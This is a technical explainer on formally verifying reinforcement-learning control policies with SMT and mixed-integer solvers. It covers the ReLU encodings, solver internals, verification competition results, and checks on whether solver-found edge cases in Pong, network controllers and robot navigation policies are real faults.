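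The researchers compared 16 networks for each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, and setting the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet (a controller called Aurora). All the networks did well under the training conditions. For Aurora, the researchers trained more than 100 networks and picked 16 that earned high rewards. They then defined a wider range of inputs for each task, such as a platform for the cart that ran from −10 to 10 instead of −2.4 to 2.4. For each of a task's 120 pairs of networks, they used bisection with an SMT solver to find the largest disagreement in that range. They averaged each network's disagreements with the others, removed the quarter of networks with the highest averages, and repeated the process on the rest.

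Simulations in new conditions showed which networks failed. The table's last column gives the probability that the same number of networks, chosen at random, would include no failures.

| Task | Failed in new conditions | Kept by the method | Failures among those kept | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 11 of 16 | 3 | 0 | 2% |
| Car in a valley | 4 of 16 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
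| Aurora | 9 of 16 | 3 | 0 | 6% |

The car result is weak evidence by itself, but the probability of getting all three results by chance is about 1 in 5,000. The method also discarded 13 networks that would have worked, so it is better at choosing a safe network than at showing that a particular network is faulty.

For the cart and the car, Amir and colleagues used a distance that counts only inputs where both networks' outputs meet a condition, such as being zero or less. Such a condition excludes inputs where one network pushes left and the other pushes right. Excluding them may help to rank networks, but someone looking for edge cases would probably want to find those inputs first.

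The tester can limit the search for disagreement to states near a state s_i on an expert trajectory by adding the constraint ‖s − s_i‖ ≤ ε.

### Two copies of one network

Zangooei and colleagues did without expert states in a different way, by giving the solver two copies of the same network. The first copy takes any state x in the operating range, and the second takes x with each feature changed by at most ε. Both states are unknown, so one search covers every pair of neighbouring states in the range.

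For policies that choose from a list, this means the winning action at the first state is no longer known in advance. The researchers therefore run a separate query for each ordered pair of winning actions that differ by at least the gap. An edge case exists if and only if at least one of these queries is sat. With k numbered actions and a gap of d, there are (k − d)(k − d + 1) queries, which is 12 for a video controller with six quality levels and a gap of 3, and 210 for a radio controller with 30 actions and a gap of 16. (The paper defines a violation as a change of more than d, but its query counts match a change of d or more.) Around a fixed expert state, the tester already knows the first action, so the radio controller would need at most 14 queries.

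The radio controller divides transmission capacity between groups of users. In one version, the solver found a lightly loaded state in which the network allocated 3 units, and a change of at most 0.001 in each input raised the allocation to 29. In a smaller version with 15 actions, a change within the radius of 0.01 cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so this was more than a swap between two nearly equal scores.

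They also tested a version of Aurora with nine inputs, which outputs the average of a random adjustment to the sending rate. They looked for a reversal, in which a small change in the inputs moves that average from 0.25 or more to −0.25 or less, or the other way round. The adjustment has a standard deviation of 0.5, so if the averages were exactly 0.25 and −0.25, both adjustments would have the same sign as their averages about 48% of the time.

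Three solvers each proved that no reversal exists when every input is restricted to the middle 70% of its range. With the full ranges, one solver found a reversal and the other two timed out. Every reversal must therefore start from a state with at least one input in the top or bottom 15% of its range. Such states make up about 96% of the total volume, because the middle 70% of all nine ranges covers only 4% of it (0.7⁹).

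A tester can't tell from the volume how often Aurora would meet such states, but could from recordings of Aurora in use. With recordings, the tester can let x vary within a box around a stretch of the expert trajectory instead of over the whole operating range. The solver then compares every pair of neighbouring states along that stretch, including pairs that fall between the recorded states.

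## Encoding the policy as constraints and solving them

A policy network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The easiest one to encode is ReLU, the max(0, x) function mentioned earlier. For a neuron with two inputs, s₁ and s₂, the constraints are

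a = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

(a ≥ 0 and h = a) or (a < 0 and h = 0)

where a is the total and h is the neuron's output. The neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Training is over by this point, so w₁, w₂ and b are plain numbers. The unknowns are the state and everything that the network calculates from it. The output layer normally has no ReLU and needs only the equation.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) uses this encoding with Z3, Microsoft's general-purpose SMT solver. Its policies choose from a list of actions, so its queries also compare the actions' scores. The largest policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which makes 128 two-way cases. To find states near expert trajectories where the policy acts very differently, the query also needs the distance and action-gap constraints from the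 previous section.

### A small Pong policy

Suppose a Pong policy receives a single number x, the ball's height above the middle of the paddle. It outputs a speed u for the paddle, and a positive speed means up. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.25)

u = h₁ − 20h₂

At the expert state x = 0.2, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0, so the paddle moves up at speed 0.2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the solver has to find an x between 0.1 and 0.3 for which u is at least 0.7 or at most −0.3. In SMT-LIB, an input language that many SMT solvers share, the whole query is:

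```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= x 0.0) x 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= x 0.25) (- x 0.25) 0.0)))
(assert (= u (- h1 (* 20.0 h2))))
(assert (and (>= x 0.1) (<= x 0.3)))
(assert (or (>= u 0.7) (<= u (- 0.3))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

("ite" stands for "if-then-else", so the fifth line means that h₁ equals x if x is at least 0, and equals 0 otherwise.)

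This query is small enough to solve by hand. Because x is at least 0.1, the first neuron is always active and h₁ = x. That leaves two cases for the second neuron.

If x ≤ 0.25, then h₂ = 0 and u = x. The speed stays between 0.1 and 0.25, so there is no hit.

If x ≥ 0.25, then h₂ = x − 0.25 and

u = x − 20(x − 0.25) = 5 − 19x.

The speed falls from 0.25 at x = 0.25 to −0.7 at x = 0.3. It is −0.3 or lower when 19x ≥ 5.3, so every x from about 0.279 to 0.3 is an edge case, and the solver returns sat. At x = 0.3 the ball is further above the paddle than at the expert state, yet the paddle moves down at speed 0.7.

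With ε = 0.05, x ranges from 0.15 to 0.25. The second neuron is never active in this range, so u = x and the solver returns unsat. The smallest radius that contains an edge case is about 0.079, the distance from 0.2 to 0.279.

A solver returns one value of x, such as 0.3, but the tester can recover the whole interval of edge cases that contains it. Running the network at x = 0.3 shows that both neurons are active, and while they are, the network computes u = 5 − 19x. Solving 5 − 19x ≤ −0.3 over the values of x that keep both neurons active gives the interval. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska used this method in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* to map where a policy prefers each action. To look for edge cases elsewhere, the tester can exclude that combination of active neurons and run the query again.

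### The mixed-integer form

Mixed-integer programming needs a different way to write "or". Each ReLU gets an on/off variable z, which must be 0 or 1. Within the radius of 0.1, the second neuron's input x − 0.25 lies between −0.15 and 0.05, and its two cases become

h₂ ≥ 0

h₂ ≥ x − 0.25

h₂ ≤ 0.05z

h₂ ≤ x − 0.25 + 0.15(1 − z)

If z = 0, the third line forces h₂ = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0.25. If z = 1, the second and fourth lines together force h₂ = x − 0.25, and the first then requires x ≥ 0.25. The tester can encode the "or" in the action gap with another on/off variable, or run two queries, one for u ≥ 0.7 and one for u ≤ −0.3.

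The constants 0.05 and 0.15 are the limits on the neuron's input. Larger constants would also be correct, but they would slow the solver down. The solver begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and finds the lowest possible value of u. With these constants, that value is −0.7, which is also the true minimum. Replacing both constants with 10 gives −100.2, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Calculating tight limits for every neuron before starting the solver is therefore worthwhile.

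Dethise and colleagues used an equivalent encoding on Pensieve, a network with about 110,000 trainable parameters that picks the quality of streamed video. Its last step, softmax, is a nonlinear function that turns six scores into probabilities. It preserves the order of the scores, so the researchers could find the most likely choice by comparing the scores.

For two chosen states, they looked for the smallest change, as a fraction of each input's range, that would alter the network's preferred quality. This is the smallest radius R(δ) from the previous section. When every input could change, the smallest changes were 8.1% and 4.2%, and the searches took 21 and 16 seconds. The slowest search, in which only some inputs could change, took about nine minutes.

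Each search called the solver several times with different radii. A mixed-integer solver can find R(δ) in one run because it can minimise a quantity as well as check constraints. In the Pong example, the tester would minimise the distance between x and 0.2 subject to u ≤ −0.3 and get 0.079.

### How solvers skip most of the cases

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible combinations. For 128 ReLUs this is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try. Once the solver knows which case applies to every ReLU, the remaining constraints are linear and quick to solve. The aim is to settle as many ReLUs as possible without trying both cases.

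Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as unrelated variables and solves only the linear constraints. In the Pong query, this might give x = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.025, which makes u exactly −0.3. But at x = 0.2 the second neuron's input is −0.05, so h₂ should be 0.

Reluplex then tries to repair the mismatch, for instance by raising the neuron's input to 0.025. That moves x to 0.275 and u to −0.225, which breaks the action-gap constraint and requires another repair. If the same ReLU keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits on it and solves the two cases separately. This approach is called lazy splitting, and many ReLUs never need to be split.

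Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came out in 2019. It also calculates bounds on each neuron's input. If these bounds show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive in the search region, Marabou does not need to split on it.

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. In the Pong query with ε = 0.1, h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.05. The lowest speed these ranges allow is 0.1 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.9, and the highest is 0.3. The bound [−0.9, 0.3] is enough to rule out a speed of 0.7 or more, but not to determine whether the speed reaches −0.3. It is looser than the true range, [−0.7, 0.25], because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same x. A speed of −0.9 would need x to be 0.1 in one neuron and 0.3 in the other.

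Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.3, h₂ never rises above the straight line (x − 0.1)/4, which joins its values at the two ends. The speed is therefore at least

x − 20(x − 0.1)/4 = 0.5 − 4x,

which is −0.7 at x = 0.3. Here the bound is exact. In a deep network, the lines for each layer usually add some slack, so the final bounds are looser.

If the bounds can't decide the query, the solver can use branch and bound, which splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. In the Pong query with ε = 0.075, x runs from 0.125 to 0.275. Interval arithmetic bounds u between −0.375 and 0.275, which doesn't rule out an edge case. Splitting on the second neuron gives bounds of [0.125, 0.25] for x ≤ 0.25 and [−0.25, 0.275] for x ≥ 0.25. Neither range reaches −0.3, so the query is unsat.

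The order in which the solver splits on ReLUs affects how much it has to search. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the example of a network with output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If the solver splits on the first ReLU and takes the inactive case, x₁ is at most 0, so the second ReLU is inactive too. The output is then 0, which is above −0.5, and this half of the search is finished. If the solver starts with the second ReLU and takes its inactive case, this only establishes that x₁ ≤ x₂, and the solver still has to split on the first.

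Solvers use rules of thumb to choose which ReLU to split on next. One rule, called polarity, is to pick the ReLU whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero, because splitting it produces two noticeably smaller problems.

### Smooth activation functions

Some policies use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It has no linear pieces, so splitting into cases never makes the problem linear. More fundamentally, no algorithm can decide every query correctly once constraints on real numbers can include functions such as sine.

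The solver dReal avoids this by accepting a small error. The user chooses a precision, say 0.001, and dReal may loosen each constraint by that amount. (This precision is also usually written δ, but it is unrelated to the action gap.) Suppose the query requires u ≤ −0.3 and the lowest speed within the radius is −0.2995. The correct result is unsat, but −0.2995 satisfies the loosened constraint u ≤ −0.299, so dReal can return sat.

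An unsat result from dReal does hold, because if nothing satisfies the looser constraints, nothing can satisfy the original ones.

Serrano and Warren used dReal in *Introspection Learning* for policies with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. They note that a false sat is easy to detect by running the network on the returned state, and they treat it as no answer. This is correct, since a false sat doesn't show that the query is unsat. The tester can rerun the query with a finer precision, which will usually take longer.

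Another option is to replace the smooth function with straight pieces. Dethise and colleagues did this for a network that decides which files to keep in a cache. They replaced its activation function, ELU, which resembles a ReLU with a smooth bend, with a ReLU shifted downwards. They found the difference generally negligible in practice but acknowledged that the substitution weakens the guarantee. Both sat and unsat results then apply to the substitute network and could be wrong for the real one. Linear bound propagation is safer because it encloses the smooth function between two lines, so it never excludes a value that the real network can produce.

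### Hard in the worst case

Reluplex (2017) proved that queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete. This means that if a query is sat, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It also means that every other problem whose solutions can be checked this way, including many in logic and scheduling, can be rewritten as a query about a ReLU network.

The evidence is a list of which ReLUs are active, since only a linear problem then remains. The rewriting relies on the fact that a ReLU can turn a continuous number into a yes-or-no variable. Let x be between 0 and 1, and require

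x − ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ 0.

The left side equals x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so the only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1. A logical condition such as "A or B or not C" then becomes x_A + x_B + (1 − x_C) ≥ 1. A method that quickly solved every network query would also quickly solve every logic puzzle built from such conditions. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

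We should therefore expect any exact solver to be very slow on some networks. We can't determine from the theorem whether a particular policy is one of them. One benchmark in the yearly competition for network verifiers consists of random logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, rewritten as ReLU networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 puzzles.

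For a policy with few inputs, 2ⁿ is also a large overestimate, because most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can't occur. With 50 ReLUs in one hidden layer, 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion, but each ReLU switches along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. A small search radius can reduce the number further, because only boundaries that pass through the search region matter. Vinzent and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where solver calls tended to be more of a problem when they covered larger regions of states.

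Difficulty also depends on how the network is built. For another benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote networks so that their outputs stayed the same but more of their ReLUs could switch on or off within the search region. The benchmark had 120 queries, including some on the original networks. The two best tools solved all 120, but PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, solved 78%.

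### What current solvers can handle

The competition, VNN-COMP, gives each tool a network, a set of constraints and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-crown"), solved 3,164, or 94%. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third, and NeuralSAT, which is organised like a conventional SMT solver, came fourth.

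We can infer little about policies from the overall percentage, since many of the queries concern image classifiers and the organisers of some benchmarks removed easy cases. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues to compare a large image network with four of the benchmarks that are closer to the test near expert states.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Tools that solved every query |
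|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 3 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 9 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 2 |
| Labelling photographs (VGG16) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network's queries are to solve. The quadrotor network is the smallest in the table, but the third-best tool solved only 11% of its queries. The photograph network is by far the largest, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its queries, some of which allowed only one pixel to change.

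ACAS Xu is the set of 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, studied in the Reluplex paper. Queries about these networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, and PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

Finding a solution is often much easier than proving that none exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for a solution by following the network's gradients, then calculates bounds once without splitting. It returned 85% as many correct sat results as the winner, but only 27% as many unsat results. A tester who only wants edge cases for training may therefore need a less powerful solver than one who wants proofs.

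In the competition, a sat result comes with a state that the organisers can run through the network, but an unsat result counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid solution. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned unsat for all 200 queries, while no other tool solved more than 62% of them. ACT got full marks, but it gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks, so its 200 unsat results need confirmation. NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid solution, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. For the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want solvers to output a checkable proof with each unsat result.

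### Learning where to split

Marabou did not compete in VNN-COMP in 2026, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among the 2025 entrants. Researchers are still improving Marabou, and in December 2025 Swisa and Katz published a version that learns which ReLU to split on.

Most solvers apply one splitting rule throughout a search and start afresh with each query. Swisa and Katz trained a network to choose the splits, first by imitating existing rules and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for splits that led to a large search. This approach suits the test near expert states because that test runs many similar queries on one policy.

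One of their experiments is also very close to that test. They took 1,000 arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network and checked whether its advice could change within a radius of 0.08, 0.09 or 0.1 of each one. They used about 5% of the queries for training and evaluated the method on the rest, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Splitting rule | Sat | Unsat | Timeout | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
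| Learned | 253 | 2,595 | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 252 | 2,574 | 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 244 | 2,550 | 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 88 | 2,319 | 563 | 750 s |

(BaBSR picks the ReLU whose split should tighten the bounds most. Pseudo-impact picks the one whose splits have helped most so far.)

The learned rule cut the average time by 5.88% compared with polarity, the best fixed rule, and by 56.20% compared with pseudo-impact, the worst. Training took about two hours and saved about 20 seconds per query over polarity, so the time saved would exceed the training time after roughly 350 queries. On a second set of queries, the original ACAS Xu safety properties, the learned rule saved about 10% over polarity.

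Even with the learned rule, Marabou timed out after an hour on 23 of the 170 safety queries. The top competition tools solved nearly the same set in under two minutes per query, but they ran on machines with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics card, while Swisa and Katz used a single processor with 2 GB of memory.

### Choosing a tool

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and PyRAT among the tools that can take a trained policy without much reformulation. The best choice depends on the activation function and what the tester wants to know.

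| Policy and query | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| A few dozen ReLUs, with unusual logical conditions on the state | Z3 |
| A larger ReLU policy, with a box of states and a linear action gap | α,β-CROWN or PyRAT |
| The same, where the tester wants an SMT solver | Marabou or NeuralSAT |
| The largest action gap or the smallest radius | A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi |
| A small policy with tanh or another smooth function | dReal |
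| A larger policy with smooth functions | α,β-CROWN |

Z3 is the easiest solver to start with because it accepts almost any constraint, but it slows down quickly as the network grows. Vinzent and colleagues set a 12-hour limit for analyses that each involved many solver calls, on policies with 32 to 128 ReLUs. Z3 alone finished only a few of these analyses, and sending the network queries to Marabou helped the most.

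Marabou treats every feature as a real number, which is a problem for features that must be whole numbers, such as a position on a grid. Vinzent and colleagues solved this with branch and bound. If Marabou returned a position of 2.4, for example, they ran it again with the position constrained to be at most 2, and then with it constrained to be at least 3. They continued until they found a solution in whole numbers or had ruled out every branch.

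A query that compares two policies, or two copies of one policy, has to describe two network runs. Until 2026 the competition's standard format, VNN-LIB, could describe only one run of one network per query. Version 2.0 allows several, and PyRAT has added support for such queries. With an older tool, the tester can merge the two networks into one that outputs the difference between their actions.

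Licences may also limit the choice of tool. α,β-CROWN needs a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on some problems. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. A newer tool, n2v, is fully open source, although it came eighth in 2026.

It makes sense to begin with the small Pong policy, because an encoding error, such as a reversed inequality, is much easier to find there than in a network with thousands of weights. A correct set-up returns sat for ε = 0.1 and unsat for ε = 0.05.

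### Reading a timeout

A report on the test should count timeouts separately, because the queries that time out can differ from the rest. In the experiment on ACAS Xu advice, pseudo-impact left 563 queries unsolved, and only 3.7% of the results it returned were sat. The learned rule returned 165 more sat results and 276 more unsat results, so 37% of the additional results were sat. Using pseudo-impact and ignoring the timeouts would have put the share of sat queries at less than half its true value. The difference was smaller for BaBSR and absent for polarity.

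A timeout often means that the query is too broad. Dethise and colleagues tested whether Pensieve's choice could change if all its past download-time measurements took arbitrary values, and the solver reached the one-hour limit without an answer. When they let only the four most recent measurements vary, the solver proved within eight seconds that the choice could not change. This proof does not cover changes to the older measurements.

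Reducing the radius works the same way. If a query times out at ε = 0.1 and is unsat at ε = 0.05, the tester can report that there is no edge case within 0.05 and that the region between 0.05 and 0.1 is undecided.

To settle the original query, the tester can split the box into smaller boxes and query them in parallel. The original query is sat if any of the smaller queries is sat, and unsat only if all of them are unsat. Halving the range of each of Pong's five features gives 32 boxes. Doing the same with 25 features would give more than 33 million, so it is better to halve only the ranges of the few features that affect the action most.

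If a mixed-integer solver runs out of time while searching for the largest action gap within the radius, it can still report the largest gap it has found and an upper bound it has proved. Suppose these are 0.31 and 0.46. The query is then unsat for δ = 0.5, because no gap can exceed 0.46, but remains undecided for δ = 0.4.

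## Checking whether a state the solver returns is a real failure

A sat result means that an edge case exists. Five further checks help determine whether it is a fault. The tester does the quickest checks first and runs the simulator only on states that have passed the other checks. As before, s_i is the expert state and s is the state the solver found.

### Run the deployed network

Most solvers treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives small examples of the difference. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. Even in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ −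 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order between runs, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs.

These differences are usually tiny, but they can matter because solvers often return states exactly on the edge of a constraint. In the small Pong policy from the previous section, the edge cases begin at x = 53/190, where the network outputs a speed of exactly −0.3. If the tester rounds x to 0.2789, the network outputs −0.2991 and the state no longer satisfies the constraint.

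The tester should therefore run both s and s_i through the deployed program, including any input scaling and action limits. The rounded state must still lie within the radius, and the two actions must still differ by at least δ. Otherwise the state is a solver artefact, which may come from rounding or from an approximate solver such as dReal, and the query remains undecided. Asking the solver for a slightly larger gap, such as 0.51 instead of 0.5, often produces a state whose gap is still at least 0.5 in the deployed program.

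A large mismatch is more worrying than a small one because it suggests an error in the encoding, such as a missing scaling step, which would make the unsat results suspect too.

The VNN-COMP organisers tightened their version of this check in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted states that slightly broke a constraint. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could turn an unsat query into a sat one, so two tools with opposite results could both be correct. The input must now meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result does not count against a tool that returned unsat. The organisers' calculation also involves rounding, so states very close to a boundary remain unsettled.

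### Ask whether the state could occur

The query's constraints may still allow impossible states, such as one whose past positions don't match its current speed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends that people check the states a verifier returns, because mismatches between a formal specification and reality are common and often unavoidable. If a state is impossible, the tester can tighten the constraints and run the query again.

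Even if a state is physically possible, the system may never reach it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes how to check this by calculating forward from the starting states to see where the system can go, or backward from a target to see which states lead to it. For a single state returned by the solver, a simulated run that arrives there is enough to show that the system can reach it.

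Proving that no run reaches the hit is much harder. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide this for every system controlled by a ReLU network, even when the system being controlled is trivial. Limiting the question to T steps helps, but a single solver query then needs T copies of the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) also tries calculating the reachable states a few steps at a time. This is often easier to solve, but errors build up, and the calculated set may include states the system cannot reach. The tester can therefore rule out a hit that lies outside the set, but should keep one that lies inside because it may be reachable.

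A failure at s can be real even if the system never reaches s, provided a sensor can report s by mistake. The tester checks this by comparing the change in each feature with the error of the sensor that measures it. If the true state is s_i, the remaining checks must use the expert's action at s_i, and the simulator must start at s_i and apply the policy's action for s. Starting the simulator at s would instead test what happens when the system is actually in s. How long the error lasts also matters, since a random error may affect one reading while a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong for the whole run.

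### Compare the policy with the expert

Next, the tester asks what the expert would do at s. If the expert also changes its action there, and its new action is close to the policy's, the hit is a legitimate switch. A human expert may need a replay of the situation, while a search procedure can start from s. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses such a search to find out whether a task is solvable. The search needs no equations for the environment because it can send actions to the simulator and observe the results.

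The policy may be fine even if the expert acts differently, since passing an obstacle on either side can be safe. The last check is to run the simulator from s twice, once with the policy in control and once with the expert. If the environment is random, the tester needs many runs of each.

If the policy succeeds from the returned state, its difference from the expert is harmless. If the policy fails and the expert succeeds, the policy has a real fault. If both fail, failure may already have been unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. The mistake was an earlier action, so the tester has to look for it further back in the run.

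Whether a state leads to failure depends on the environment as well as the policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a network trained to play a toy version of Pong and a decision tree extracted from it. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, which a solver can handle easily. Both the network and the tree played perfectly in trial runs, but the solver Z3 found a starting position for the ball, near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle oscillates and may miss. After the paddle was made slightly longer, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Bastani et al. could not prove this for the Atari version because they had no model of its dynamics.

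The table gives the checks in order.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run the deployed network at s and s_i | The actions differ by less than δ, or s breaks a constraint | Solver artefact |
| Compare s with physical limits | No real situation matches it | Impossible state |
| Look for a route to s, or a sensor error that would report it | Proof that there is neither | Impossible state |
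| Ask the expert to act | The expert acts like the policy | Legitimate switch |
| Run the simulator | The policy succeeds | Harmless difference |
| Run the simulator | The policy fails and the expert succeeds | Real fault, in this action or a later one |
| Run the simulator | Both fail | Undecided; examine earlier actions |

### One hit in Pong

The small Pong policy had an edge case at x = 0.3, near the expert state x = 0.2, where x is the ball's height above the middle of the paddle. The checks require some rules for the game, so suppose the court is 1 unit high, the ball flies level, and it arrives in ten steps. The paddle covers 0.12 on either side of its middle. The paddle's speed is limited to 1, and in each step it moves a tenth of its speed. The expert always moves towards the ball at speed x.

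The deployed network outputs 0.2 at the expert state and −0.7 at the state the solver found, so the gap of 0.9 is not a solver artefact. This state is possible, for instance with the ball at a height of 0.9 and the paddle at 0.6, and it arises whenever the opponent returns the ball at that height. The expert would move up at speed 0.3 in this state, but the policy moves down, so the policy's change of direction is not legitimate.

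The remaining check is to run the simulator. With the expert in control, x shrinks by a tenth in every step and is 0.105 when the ball arrives, so the paddle returns it. With the policy in control, the first step takes x to 0.37. The network's output there is −2.03, which the game limits to −1. The paddle keeps moving down until it misses the ball, so the policy has a real fault.

With the ball only three steps away, the expert would miss too, because x would still be 0.219. But a paddle moving up at full speed would be in position after two steps. The expert's miss therefore doesn't prove that the point was lost. To find out, the tester has to consider every way of playing on from that state.

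### Violations in 780 robot policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) built several of these checks into their queries in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. They studied policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each policy received seven distance readings from a laser scanner and the target's direction and distance. It had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and chose between moving 5 cm forward, turning 30° left and turning 30° right.

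One study trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. It then used Marabou to search each policy for violations of six properties, for a total of 4,680 queries.

For the three properties about collisions, the solver looked for readings with an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away, straight ahead or 30° to one side, where the policy still chose to move forward. All the other readings had to be at least 20 cm, so the robot had room to turn on the spot. Any violation was therefore harmful and avoidable by construction, so the researchers did not need an expert for comparison. They excluded readings below 13.5 cm because the scanner sits in the middle of the robot, whose body takes up that space.

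The other three properties concerned endless turning, either alternately right and left or in full circles in one direction. These queries covered 2 or 12 consecutive steps, so the readings had to be consistent from one step to the next. The scanner's beams are 30° apart and each turn is 30°, so after a turn six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new.

| Violation | Sat | Unsat | No result |
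|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 699 | 81 | 0 |
| Collision on the left | 710 | 70 | 0 |
| Collision on the right | 717 | 63 | 0 |
| Alternating turns | 619 | 160 | 1 |
| Full circles to the left | 87 | 460 | 233 |
| Full circles to the right | 206 | 356 | 218 |

Of the queries, 3,038 (65%) found a violation. Nearly all the queries without a result were 12-step queries that reached the 12-hour limit. Of the 780 policies, 752 had at least one collision violation, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six tests. One of these could move forward with an obstacle a little over 42 cm ahead, while the other was more cautious and needed about 88 cm.

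Rounding is unlikely to explain the collision results, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the score for moving forward exceeded the other scores by a margin larger than 75% of the margins they had seen in ordinary runs.

It is less certain that the robot would reach these states. The robot has no map and could meet obstacles in any arrangement, so the researchers allowed every combination of readings within the limits. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the bad combinations occur. The high success rates in training suggest that many of them are rare. The endless turns also depend on the policy being deterministic. Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and the researchers made these deterministic for the test. A policy that kept some randomness could eventually break out of the loop.

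They then ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones they had flagged were flawed. A video shows some of the results. These runs are evidence that such violations can be real, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs, the share of violations that the robot reproduced, or a false-alarm rate.

### Finding the action that caused the failure

The action responsible for a simulated failure can come long before the crash. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find it. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens by chance. They define a bug as a safe state from which the tested policy can fail, and a fault as an action the policy takes in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one.

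Their example is a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state 27 steps earlier, where the car turned a corner, is also a bug by this definition, because the policy goes on to crash and a better policy would not. Yet turning the corner may have been the right decision. Finding a risky state shows that something goes wrong later in the run, while finding a fault identifies the decision after which failure could no longer be ruled out.

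The method searches simulated runs for one that ends in failure, then works backwards through it, checking whether each state is safe. The researchers' fastest algorithm for this check, TarjanSafe, tries an action and examines every outcome that chance could produce. If any outcome can lead to unavoidable failure, the algorithm tries another action, and if no actions are left, the state is unsafe. The state is safe if the algorithm finds a way to reach the goal or to loop forever without failing. It stores its results so that it doesn't repeat work when checking earlier states in the run.

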